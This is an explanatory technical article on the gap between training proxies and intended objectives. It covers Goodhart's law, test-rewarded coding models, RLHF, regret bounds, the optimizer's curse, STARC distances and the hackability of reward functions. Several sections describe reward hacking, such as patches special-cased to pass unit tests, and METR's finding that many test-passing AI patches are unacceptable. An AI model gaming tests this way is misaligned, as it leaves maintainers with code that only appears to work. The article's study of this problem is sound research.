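# Bounding the gap between a training proxy and the intended objective in learned systems

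## What is the gap between a training objective and the one its designers intend?

Training adjusts a machine learning system until it scores well on some measurable quantity. Often that quantity is a proxy objective, which stands in for an intended objective that the designers care about but cannot measure directly. For example, Amazon wanted a tool to identify strong job candidates and trained one on the résumés of people it had already hired. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) reports that the tool reproduced the gender imbalance in past hiring and gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

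Rudner and Toner distinguish three specifications. The ideal specification is everything the designers want, the design specification is the formula they put into the system, and the revealed specification is how the system behaves in the world. The ideal and design specifications differ when the formula leaves something out. The revealed specification differs from the design specification when training does not fully satisfy the formula, or when the system meets conditions unlike those of its training.

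Goodhart's law is the usual adage for the risk of relying on a proxy: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it this wording in 1997. The adage is qualitative. Researchers have tried to quantify the risk by stating conditions under which the proxy and the intended objective can differ by at most a given amount after training.

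### A coding model trained on tests

A language model can be trained to repair faults in software. It receives a description of a fault and the project's code, then writes a patch, a set of edits to that code. Unit tests, short programs that check whether pieces of code return the expected results, then run on the edited project. The model earns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of patch that earned reward more likely. *PreciseCoder* (2026), a paper on automated debugging, describes a common recipe, reported by leading AI laboratories, in which unit-test outcomes are the sole reward.

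The designers want code that is correct and that other people can maintain. Tests cover part of that. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how the team builds such tests from changes that programmers made to real projects. The tests must fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code, which shows that they can tell one bad version from one good version. They may still reject other good versions (false negatives). For example, the team found tests that required the output to include a typing error from the original code. Tests may also accept other bad versions (false positives), such as a patch that checks for the inputs used in the tests and returns the right answers only for those. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on code quality, points out that such special-cased code can count as correct and still be unmaintainable.

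METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the difference between the two standards. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the fault. The models had one attempt each and no chance to respond to feedback. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share may differ for later systems. The study compares two ways of grading the same patches, so it does not isolate the effect of training on tests.

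The notation for this example is close to that of *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). A policy π is the rule that turns a task into a patch, which here is the model. The base policy π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning. The intended reward R is 1 when a patch is correct and maintainable and 0 otherwise, while the proxy reward R̃ is 1 when the patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise. J(π, R) is the policy's expected intended reward, which here is the share of tasks on which it writes a correct and maintainable patch. J(π, R̃) is the share on which its patch passes the tests.

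### When people supply the reward

Few tasks come with tests, so developers often build the proxy from human judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers to produce the base policy. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which response each person prefers. From these comparisons they train a reward model, which gives every response a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the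 base policy. They include the penalty because a reward model that predicts people's choices well on familiar responses can fail on the unusual ones that optimisation finds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that production teams usually keep updating the comparisons and the reward model after the first pass.

### Proxy gap, regret and change against the base policy

"The gap" can mean several things, and a result about one may imply nothing about another. The proxy gap of a policy π is J(π, R̃) − J(π, R), the amount by which the proxy overstates the policy's value. Regret is the highest J(π′, R) that any available policy π′ reaches, minus J(π, R) for the policy π that training produced. The change from the base policy π₀ is J(π, R) − J(π₀, R), which shows whether training helped.

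Suppose that only three policies are available.

| Policy | Share passing the tests, J(π, R̃) | Share acceptable, J(π, R) | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy π₀ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Policy B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Training on the tests selects policy A, which has the highest pass rate. A has a proxy gap of 0.35 and a regret of 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, because policy B was available. It improves slightly on the base policy, by 0.05.

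A policy can have a large proxy gap and no regret. If the tests overstated every policy by the same 0.30, the pass rates would still rank the policies correctly and training would select the best one. A policy can also have regret without a proxy gap. Suppose the chosen policy passes the tests on 50% of tasks and writes acceptable patches on 50%, while a rival writes acceptable patches on 80% but passes on only 45% because the tests require details that a good programmer would change. The chosen policy then has a proxy gap of zero and a regret of 0.30. If the designers skip training and keep π₀ from the table, the change against the base policy is zero by definition, although the regret is 0.20.

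These differences affect what people call a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues use the term reward hacking only when optimising the proxy lowers the intended reward below the base policy's. Policy A would not qualify, despite its proxy gap of 0.35. The sign of the gap also varies between definitions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap for a single output as true reward minus proxy reward, so an output whose reward the proxy overstates has a negative gap.

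The three quantities also require different measurements. The proxy gap requires both rewards to be on the same scale, as pass rates and acceptance rates are. Human comparisons determine only the differences between reward-model scores, so the scores have no natural zero and need calibration before the proxy gap is meaningful. Regret and the change against the base policy involve only the intended reward. To estimate the change, reviewers need samples from two policies. To estimate regret, they would also need to know how good the best available policy is, which is usually unknown.

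### Where the shortfall comes from

Suppose the best available policy would write acceptable patches for 70% of tasks like those in training, but the policy the designers end up with does so for 48% of tasks in use. The 22-point difference can come from four sources.

The proxy may leave out something the designers want. Tests do not measure readability, so the policy with the highest pass rate over an unlimited supply of tasks differs from the one the designers want. Suppose it writes acceptable patches 60% of the time, 10 percentage points less than the policy they want. Adding more tasks with the same kind of test would not close this gap.

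The designers also have only a finite number of tasks or, in RLHF, comparisons. The policy that scores best on this sample does so partly by chance, and it scores perhaps 54% on new tasks of the same kind. This is a loss of another 6 points, which more data would reduce.

Next, training may stop before it reaches the policy with the highest score. Suppose the policy it produces reaches 56%, which recovers 2 points instead of losing more. This is possible because, when the proxy is flawed, the policy that maximises it exactly can be worse than one that falls somewhat short.

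The rate drops by the last 8 points, from 56% to 48%, when people use the model outside its training conditions, for example on a programming language that hardly appeared in the training tasks. The total is 10 + 6 − 2 + 8 = 22 points.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies an older decomposition of this kind, from statistical learning theory, to general-purpose AI. It splits a model's excess error into approximation error (no model of the given design can represent the ideal solution), estimation error and optimisation error, and treats misspecification of the objective separately. Its estimation error includes failure under new conditions. The 22 points above include no approximation error because they are measured against the best policy that the model could represent. Approximation and estimation error are never negative, but optimisation error can be, although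 the paper describes all three as non-negative. It is negative when an early-stopped model does better on fresh data than the exact minimiser of the training loss.

A bound usually addresses one or two of the four sources and assumes the others are absent. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) addresses estimation, proving that with enough preference data the learned policy comes within a small ε of a comparison policy that the data cover well. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the true reward, which sets the specification error to zero. Convergence theorems address the third source, training that misses its optimum, but many of them are weaker when training is non-convex. A result that assumes a limit on the difference between R̃ and R can cover both specification and estimation, since it does not depend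 on why the two differ. To hold under new conditions, a bound needs some limit on how much those conditions differ from the training conditions.

Maier and colleagues stress that a bound on error in the training objective R̃ does not bound the loss on the intended objective R, which can be arbitrarily large. Any result that bounds the loss on R must therefore add an assumption connecting R̃ to R, and most of the argument about these results concerns whether that assumption is believable.

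### Two measures of distance from the base policy

One common kind of assumption is that the proxy is reasonably accurate on what the base policy does. Its usefulness depends on how far training has moved the policy, and there are two standard ways to measure that. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, taken under the new policy:

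KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the same ratio, without the logarithm, under the base policy:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(y) [π(y)/π₀(y) − 1]²

Suppose every patch is either ordinary or special-cased to the tests. The base policy writes special-cased patches 1% of the time, and the trained policy writes them 10% of the time. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the base policy is 0.9 ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144. The chi-squared divergence is 0.99 × (0.909 − 1)² + 0.01 × (10 − 1)² ≈ 0.008 + 0.810 = 0.818.

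If special-cased patches are much rarer at the start, at one in 10,000, and training again brings them to 10%, the KL divergence rises to about 0.60, roughly four times its earlier value. The chi-squared divergence rises to about 99.8, which is 122 times higher than before. Chi-squared grows much more because it squares the ratio of the new probability to the old one, while KL takes the ratio's logarithm. A policy can therefore take up behaviour that was almost absent before training and still have a modest KL divergence.

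Huang and colleagues measure how well the base policy π₀ covers the outputs of another policy π by averaging π(y)/π₀(y) over outputs drawn from π. This coverage coefficient equals 1 + χ², with χ² defined as above, so it is 1.8 in the first case and 100.8 in the second. The number of comparisons their guarantee requires grows with the coefficient for the policy one hopes to match.

For a model that writes a single response, these formulas compare probabilities of responses. A coding agent that opens files and runs commands also affects what it encounters next. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, the distributions of situations and actions that each policy visits over time. J(π, R) is the average of R over the policy's occupancy measure, so limiting how far the occupancy measure moves helps limit how much J(π, R) can change.

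### What a bound consists of

A bound limits a quantity under some assumption, and it matters whether anyone can compute the limit without access to the intended objective. For example, suppose maintainers review a random sample of n = 400 patches from policy A and accept 180, or 45%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true acceptance rate lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.068. If the pass rate of 80% is known exactly, the proxy gap of policy A lies between about 0.28 and 0.42.

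The calculation assumes that the patches are independent draws from one fixed policy on one fixed distribution of tasks, and that a maintainer's decision is the intended reward. The second assumption is shaky, because METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged. The calculation bounds the proxy gap of policy A. It does not bound regret, since nobody reviewed the alternatives, and it stops holding once further training changes the policy. It requires 400 direct observations of the intended objective.

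Most of the theoretical work aims to use fewer observations, or none from the new policy, which requires stronger assumptions. Reviewers can estimate how well R̃ and R correlate on the base policy's outputs before optimisation starts, and Laidlaw and colleagues build on that correlation. But nobody can check the proxy's largest error across all possible outputs without judging outputs that no policy has yet produced. A limit that depends on this error may be a valid theorem and still not give the designers a number they can use.

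A bound is vacuous when it rules out no possible value. Acceptance rates lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed 1, and a theorem that limits regret to 1.4 is vacuous even if its proof is correct. Hoeffding's inequality is also vacuous with a single reviewed patch, where the margin is 1.36. With 40 reviews the margin is 0.21, which is small enough to show that policy A's proxy gap is above zero if the observed rates are the same.

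## Does a small error in the proxy guarantee a small loss once the proxy is optimised?

In classification the answer is often yes, because researchers chose the proxy with this question in mind. The designers of a spam filter, for example, want as few mistakes as possible, but the number of mistakes is hard to train on because it jumps when a prediction flips and stays flat otherwise, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025), minimising mistakes directly is a combinatorial problem, so typical algorithms instead run gradient descent on a better-behaved proxy, called the surrogate loss.

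### Surrogate losses in classification

Suppose the classifier gives each input a score f and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. If y is the correct label, the exponential loss is e^(−yf), which is small for a confident correct score and large for a confident wrong one. The surrogate risk is the average of this loss. The excess surrogate risk is its distance above the lowest value that any classifier could reach, and the excess error is the same difference for the share of mistakes. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, linked the two by an inequality:

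ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk

The function ψ depends on the loss. For the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), so an excess surrogate risk of 0.02 allows an excess error of up to √(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.2, ten times as large. When the excess surrogate risk is small, the bound on the excess error is roughly the square root of twice that risk, so halving the bound requires cutting the risk to a quarter. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), ψ(θ) = θ, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.02 allows an excess error of at most 0.02.

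An example with one kind of input shows where the exponential formula comes from. Suppose the label is +1 for 60% of such inputs. A classifier that predicts −1 is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%, an excess error of 0.2. The lowest possible expected loss is 2√(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.980, at a score of about 0.2. Predicting −1 requires a score of zero or less, which gives an expected loss of at least 1. The wrong prediction therefore raises the surrogate risk by at least 0.020 above its minimum. If all inputs are of this kind, a classifier with scores just below zero comes arbitrarily close to this bound. For a mixture of inputs, the inequality follows from the convexity of ψ.

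The limit is much tighter when labels are predictable. If every label is at least 90% certain given the input, each wrong prediction adds at least 0.8 to the expected error and at least half as much to the surrogate risk. An excess surrogate risk of 0.02 then means an excess error of at most 0.04. *Large margin classifiers*, by the same three authors, covers low-noise problems like this.

These results cover only the change from one loss to another. They assume that the recorded labels are the ones the designers want and that both risks are measured on the same distribution of inputs. In classification, knowing the correct label also gives the loss of every possible prediction. Reward learning lacks this advantage, because a human rating of one response reveals little about a response that nobody has seen.

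The inequality also compares a classifier with the best of all conceivable classifiers, whereas training searches a restricted set H, such as linear models or networks of one design. Awasthi, Mao and Mohri developed H-consistency bounds for this situation. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) defines them as upper limits on the target estimation error in terms of the surrogate estimation error, where both errors are measured from the best member of H. The bounds contain a further quantity, the minimizability gap. This is the lowest average loss that one member of H can reach, minus the average loss if one could pick a different member of H for every input. In simplified form, a bound reads:

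error above the best in H + error gap ≤ Γ(surrogate risk above the best in H + surrogate gap)

For the exponential loss, Γ is the inverse of ψ if members of H can give any single input any score. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) notes that the gaps are zero when the problem is realizable, that is, when some member of H fits it perfectly, and the guarantee then has its earlier form.

When the gaps are large, a model that minimises the surrogate exactly can still have a high error. Suppose 90% of inputs have x = 1 and label +1, while 10% have x = 10 and label −1. Each model in H multiplies x by a weight w and predicts the sign of the result. Any positive w classifies 90% of inputs correctly. But the average exponential loss, 0.9e^(−w) + 0.1e^(10w), is lowest at w ≈ −0.01, which misclassifies 90% of inputs. That model has no excess surrogate risk within H, yet its error is 0.8 above the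 lowest achievable in H. This is consistent with the H-consistency bound, which permits an excess error of up to 0.9 here because the surrogate gap is 0.9995 and the error gap is 0.1.

### When the error is small for every policy

Outside classification, designers rarely get to choose a proxy with such a theorem attached. A general guarantee is still available if the proxy is accurate enough for every policy. Suppose that J(π, R̃) and J(π, R) differ by at most ε for each available policy π. Let π* be the best policy by the intended reward and π̂ the best by the proxy. The regret of π̂ splits into three differences:

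J(π*, R) − J(π̂, R) = [J(π*, R) − J(π*, R̃)] + [J(π*, R̃) − J(π̂, R̃)] + [J(π̂, R̃) − J(π̂, R)]

Each outer bracket is at most ε by assumption. The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest proxy value, so the regret is at most 2ε.

The factor of two is necessary. If two policies have true values of 0.60 and 0.50, a proxy with errors of 0.05 can score both at 0.55, and choosing the worse one loses 0.10. If training stops short of the best proxy value by κ, the middle bracket can be as large as κ and the limit becomes 2ε + κ. In tasks with many steps, errors add up across the steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, which gives each step 99% of the weight of the one before, total reward can reach 100. An error of 0.01 per step can then change the total by 1, so regret can reach 2.

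The middle bracket in the proof is never positive, so regret is at most the proxy gap of π̂ minus that of π*. An error shared by every policy therefore cancels. For policies A and B in the earlier table, this bound is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the actual regret was 0.15.

### Why overrated options do more damage

The 2ε bound treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but their effects differ. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a sharper result that separates them. In the notation used here, their Theorem 1 is:

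regret ≤ min over π of ([J(π*, R) − J(π, R)] + [J(π, R) − J(π, R̃)]) + max over π of [J(π, R̃) − J(π, R)]

If there are infinitely many policies, the minimum and maximum become an infimum and a supremum. The first bracket inside the minimum is how much worse a policy is than the best one, and the second is how much the proxy underrates it. The minimum is small if there is at least one good policy that the proxy does not underrate by much. The final term is the proxy's largest overestimate of any policy, so it is small only if the proxy overrates no policy by much.

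In the proof, J(π, R) cancels inside the minimum, which leaves the best intended value minus the highest proxy value. Adding the chosen policy's proxy gap to this difference gives its regret exactly, and that gap cannot exceed the largest gap of any policy. The bound is therefore an equality whenever the policy with the highest proxy value is also the one the proxy overestimates most. This is the case for the three coding policies, where the difference is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20, the largest overestimate is 0.35, and their sum is the regret of 0.15.

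Suppose there are 1,000 options with intended values between 0 and 1. The proxy scores 999 of them exactly, and the best of these is worth 0.95. The last option is worth 0, but the proxy gives it 1. The mean error is only 0.001, yet optimising the proxy always picks the last option, so the regret is 0.95. Someone who checks 100 options at random has a 90% chance of finding no error. The 2ε bound is no help here, because the largest error is 1, which gives a limit of 2, and the regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

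Underrating an option does little harm in this example. If the last option is worth 1 and the proxy scores it 0, the mean error is again 0.001, but optimisation picks the option worth 0.95, so the regret is 0.05. The proxy could also underrate hundreds of other options without adding to the regret, as long as it scored the 0.95 option correctly.

Buckman and colleagues apply the theorem to learning from a fixed dataset, where the system must choose a policy from recorded experience and cannot try anything new. A naïve algorithm estimates how good each policy would be, without allowing for uncertainty, and picks the one with the highest estimate. Its guarantee includes the uncertainty about the most uncertain policy. Even almost unlimited data from a near-optimal policy does not reduce that uncertainty, because it contains no information about policies that behave differently.

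They argue that this worst case is close to typical. Most tasks have an enormous number of bad policies and few good ones, and no dataset covers more than a fraction of them, so some bad policy will probably get a high estimate by mistake. They cite deep reinforcement learning benchmarks as evidence, since researchers have often found overestimation together with poor performance there. But the argument is informal, and it is weaker when policies share the same errors. If the data make a whole family of policies look better by a similar amount, the ranking within that family still holds. The theorem is also why they prefer pessimistic algorithms, which score each policy by a cautious estimate.

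### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest proxy score leads to an overestimate of its value on average, even when the proxy is unbiased. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three alternatives that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that alternative and expects its estimated value will be disappointed by that amount on average.

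Disappointment here means the proxy gap of the chosen option. Regret is zero in this example because the alternatives are equally good. In general, regret is at most the chosen option's proxy gap minus the best option's. With unbiased estimates the best option's gap averages zero, so expected regret cannot exceed expected disappointment. For N options with normal errors of standard deviation σ, the expected disappointment is at most σ√(2 ln N). With σ = 0.05, this bound is 0.19 for 1,000 options and 0.26 for a million. The overestimate grows with the number of options, but slowly as long as the errors are normal.

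Disappointment also depends on how close the options' true values are. If one option is far better than the rest, it is usually chosen because it is better, and its estimate is not especially inflated. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their numbers on this point after finding an error in their simulation, but the corrected results still show expected disappointment falling as the true values move apart.

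Their remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates. Suppose that the options' true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Option P has an estimate of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2, and option Q has an estimate of 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies P's estimate by 1/(1 + 4) and Q's by 1/(1 + 0.25), which gives 0.6 and 1.6, so Q is the better choice despite its lower original estimate. If all the estimates were equally reliable, the adjustment would shrink them all by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged, so it would remove the disappointment without reducing the regret.

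The adjustment requires a prior distribution of true values. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar article a year later. In such a model, the estimates help determine the prior. The analyst still needs to know how large the errors are and whether they favour particular options. If tests systematically pass patches that special-case the test inputs, an analyst who treats the errors as symmetric noise will not correct for that bias.

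### Small average error on the training distribution

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its average error on held-out examples from some data distribution. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed test error above zero, some data distributions allow high regret. Fluri and colleagues use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low error on its data distribution but optimising it produces a policy with high regret.

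A simple calculation shows that the statements are compatible. Suppose the data distribution gives every option a probability of at least p, and the mean absolute error under it is ε. Regret is then at most the sum of the errors on the best option and the chosen option, which is at most ε/p. With p = 0.001, a mean error of 0.0001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.1. A developer who knows p can keep reducing the error until the guarantee is good enough. But if the error is fixed at 0.0001 and the distribution can vary, the distribution may give some bad option a probability of 0.0001. The proxy can then overrate that option by 1 without the mean error exceeding 0.0001. In the example with 1,000 options, ε and p are both 0.001 if each option is equally likely, so the guarantee is a regret of at most 1.

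A language model has so many possible responses that p is tiny for most of them, so it is not possible to achieve an error as low as this argument requires. Fluri and colleagues also proved that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, give a version that depends on coverage instead of the rarest possible response. For each prompt they consider every response that some candidate reward model would rank first. They take the largest value of 1/π₀(response) among these and average it over prompts to get a coefficient C. A policy that always picks the response with the highest learned reward has regret of at most

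2√(C − 1) × root-mean-square error,

where the error is an average over the base policy's responses, after subtracting its mean for each prompt. If the rarest response that matters has a probability of 1% on every prompt, C is 100. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 then limits regret to 0.20. If the probability is one in 10,000, the limit is 2.0, which is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1.

The square root appears because a response with probability 0.01 contributes only 1% of its squared error to the average, so its error can be √99, or about ten, times the root-mean-square error. As in the proof of the 2ε bound, such an error can occur twice, once for the best response and once for the chosen one. For a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt, the average of 1/π₀ is the coverage coefficient 1 + χ² from the previous section.

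A better learning algorithm cannot remove this dependence on coverage in general. Lee and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound, meaning that every possible learner does at least this badly on some problem in a given class. Let ε now be the mean squared error of the best reward function among the candidates, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any C of at least 2 and any ε up to 1/(32C), given enough observations, there are problems on which every learner has an expected regret of at least

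(1/48) × [√(Cε) + √(C log₂|F| / N)]

for some true reward. Here |F| is the number of candidate reward functions and N the number of observations. The second term shrinks as data accumulate and the first does not.

In the hard problems, each prompt has two responses, one of which the base policy gives with probability 1/C. On many prompts, all the candidate reward functions score the two responses equally. Under the true reward, the rare response is slightly better on some of these prompts and slightly worse on others, and there are too many prompts to learn which from the data. A mistake about the rare response has weight 1/C in the mean squared error, but full weight in the regret once the policy chooses that response.

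For C = 100 and ε = 0.0003, the root-mean-square error is 0.017 and √(Cε) is 0.17. The lower bound guarantees a regret of only about 0.004, while the upper bound for an error of that size is 0.34. The two bounds grow with C and ε in the same way, but they differ here by a factor of nearly 100. The lower bound also uses more prompts as N grows, so it does not show that regret would persist in one fixed problem with unlimited data. According to the paper, which is from September 2026, AI tools helped to write the proofs and at least two authors verified each AI-generated one.

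### Errors that do not affect the choice

Average error can mislead even when every response is common. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which the reward function with the smaller error leads to the worse choice. The case has two equally frequent prompts and two responses. The first response is better by 0.125 on both prompts, but all rewards are 0.75 higher on the first prompt, perhaps because that prompt is easier. The base policy gives the better response 25% of the time on the first prompt and 75% of the time on the second.

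There are two candidate reward functions, and neither depends on the prompt. The first scores the better response 0.125 and the worse one 0, which is the right order and the right difference, but its mean squared error is 0.28 because it omits the bonus on the first prompt. The second scores them 0.3125 and 0.5625, their average rewards in the data. Its error is only 0.11, but it ranks the worse response higher because that response mostly appeared with the first prompt, which is easier. Fitting the rewards directly selects the second function, while fitting the differences between responses to the same prompt selects the first, since the bonus cancels.

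They also tested the two methods on responses from a small Llama model to 1,000 prompts, with an existing reward model as the true reward. With 512 labelled responses per prompt, fitting differences reduced regret by 10% to 24%, depending on which of three reward models supplied the rewards. In simulations without a prompt-specific bonus, however, direct fitting had lower regret.

### STARC distances

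The example suggests that a measure of error should ignore differences between rewards that cannot change the ranking of policies. In *STARC* (standardised reward comparison), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) built a family of distances on this principle for tasks with many steps. They point out that an ordinary distance between reward functions is unsuitable, because multiplying a reward by 100 changes it greatly but does not change how it ranks policies. A reward close to zero everywhere is also close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

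Two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first is multiplying the reward by a positive number. The second is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The third is shifting reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward.

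A STARC distance is computed in three steps:

1. Canonicalise. Replace each reward by a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping or by shifts among outcomes. One way is to take the expected value of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′), where V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s under some fixed policy.
2. Normalise. Divide the result by its size, as measured by a norm, so that scale no longer matters. A reward that canonicalises to zero stays zero.
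3. Measure. Take the distance between the two normalised rewards.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use half the Euclidean distance in the last step, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. With a single state and a fixed policy that picks actions at random, canonicalising subtracts the average reward. Suppose three actions have intended rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean gives 1, 0 and −1, and dividing by the length √2 gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The table shows the procedure applied to three proxies.

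| Proxy rewards for the three actions | Ordinary Euclidean distance | STARC distance | Regret of the proxy's best action, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 2 | 9.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.83 | 1 | 1 |

The proxy in the top row is farthest from the intended reward by the ordinary measure, but it equals four times that reward plus 2 and ranks every policy correctly.

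Skalse and colleagues define worst-case regret as the most that the intended reward can fall when moving from one policy to another with at least as high a proxy value. For the proxy 1, 2, 0, this is larger than the regret in the table. A policy that splits evenly between the second and third actions has a proxy value of 1, the same as the first action, but its intended value is 0.5 instead of 2. Moving from the first action to this policy therefore loses 1.5, or 0.75 of the range.

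They prove that for every STARC distance d there are positive constants L and U, which depend on the environment, such that

L × range × d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × range × d,

where the range is the difference between the highest and lowest J(π, R). A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

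J(π, R) is the average of R over the policy's occupancy measure, so changing the policy changes the intended and proxy values in proportion to how far the occupancy measure moves in the direction of each reward. If the two canonicalised rewards point in nearly the same direction, a move that does not lower the proxy value can lower the intended value only slightly, which gives the upper bound. If they point in different directions, some move lowers the intended value without lowering the proxy value. The possible occupancy measures extend in every relevant direction, so some pair of policies differs by a small move of this kind, which gives the lower bound.

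In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD. Estimates in a simulated robot-arm task were less accurate. The true distance between a reward and a shaped version of it is zero, but sampling noise produced an estimate of 0.90. For comparison, the estimated distance between the reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates put the rewards in the expected order, but an error as large as 0.90 makes an estimate unusable in the inequality above. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, whereas this task is continuous.

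Computing the distance between R̃ and R requires knowing R. A researcher can do this in a benchmark with a known reward, but a developer who had the intended reward in usable form would train on it directly. The distances are more useful in proofs. If a theorem shows that some kind of data and learning procedure always yields a reward within a certain distance of the true one, the upper bound also limits the regret. Skalse and Abate use the distances this way to study systems that infer a person's goals from behaviour, and ask how wrong the assumed model of human behaviour can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

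The upper bound is also stricter than many applications need. It covers every pair of policies, including bad ones that no sensible training run would reach, so a proxy that is wrong only about those policies can still be a large distance from the intended objective. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition of regret as fairly strong and suggest that a weaker criterion might allow more permissive measures.

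## When does further optimisation of a proxy make the intended result worse?

Training raises a policy's proxy value in many small steps, and some of these steps may lower its intended value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies rule this out. They call a pair of rewards hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, with

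J(π′, R̃) > J(π, R̃) and J(π′, R) < J(π, R).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may rate two policies as equal when one is better, but it never ranks them in the wrong order.

The coding policies in the first section are a hackable case because moving from policy B to policy A raises the pass rate from 0.70 to 0.80 but lowers the acceptance rate from 0.60 to 0.45. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking did not cover policy A. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that their definition is less strict.

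### Why unhackable proxies are so rare

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all.

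This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room with some probability strictly between 0 and 1. Raising the probability of cleaning the attic by 0.1 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 increases the proxy value by 0.1 and reduces the intended value by 0.1. A small enough version of this trade is possible from any such starting point.

Their main theorem generalises this example. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. The theorem applies when the available policies contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. In that case, any unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards is equivalent.

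The proof uses the same geometry as the STARC bounds. Inside an open set, the occupancy measure can move a little in any direction that the environment allows. One of these moves raises the proxy value and lowers the intended value, unless the two values always change in a fixed proportion. A positive proportion makes the rewards equivalent, and a negative one makes them rank all policies in opposite orders.

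Restricting attention to policies within some ε > 0 of the highest value does not help, because the set of such policies contains an open set. The same is true of nearly deterministic policies.

A neural network does not quite satisfy the theorem's assumption. It has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so the policies it can represent need not contain an open set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem again using gradients, and the first step of that proof also works for a network's parameters. If the gradients of the intended and proxy values point in different directions at a given parameter setting, some small change to the parameters raises the proxy value and lowers the intended one. For a learned proxy, the two gradients are very unlikely to be aligned everywhere.

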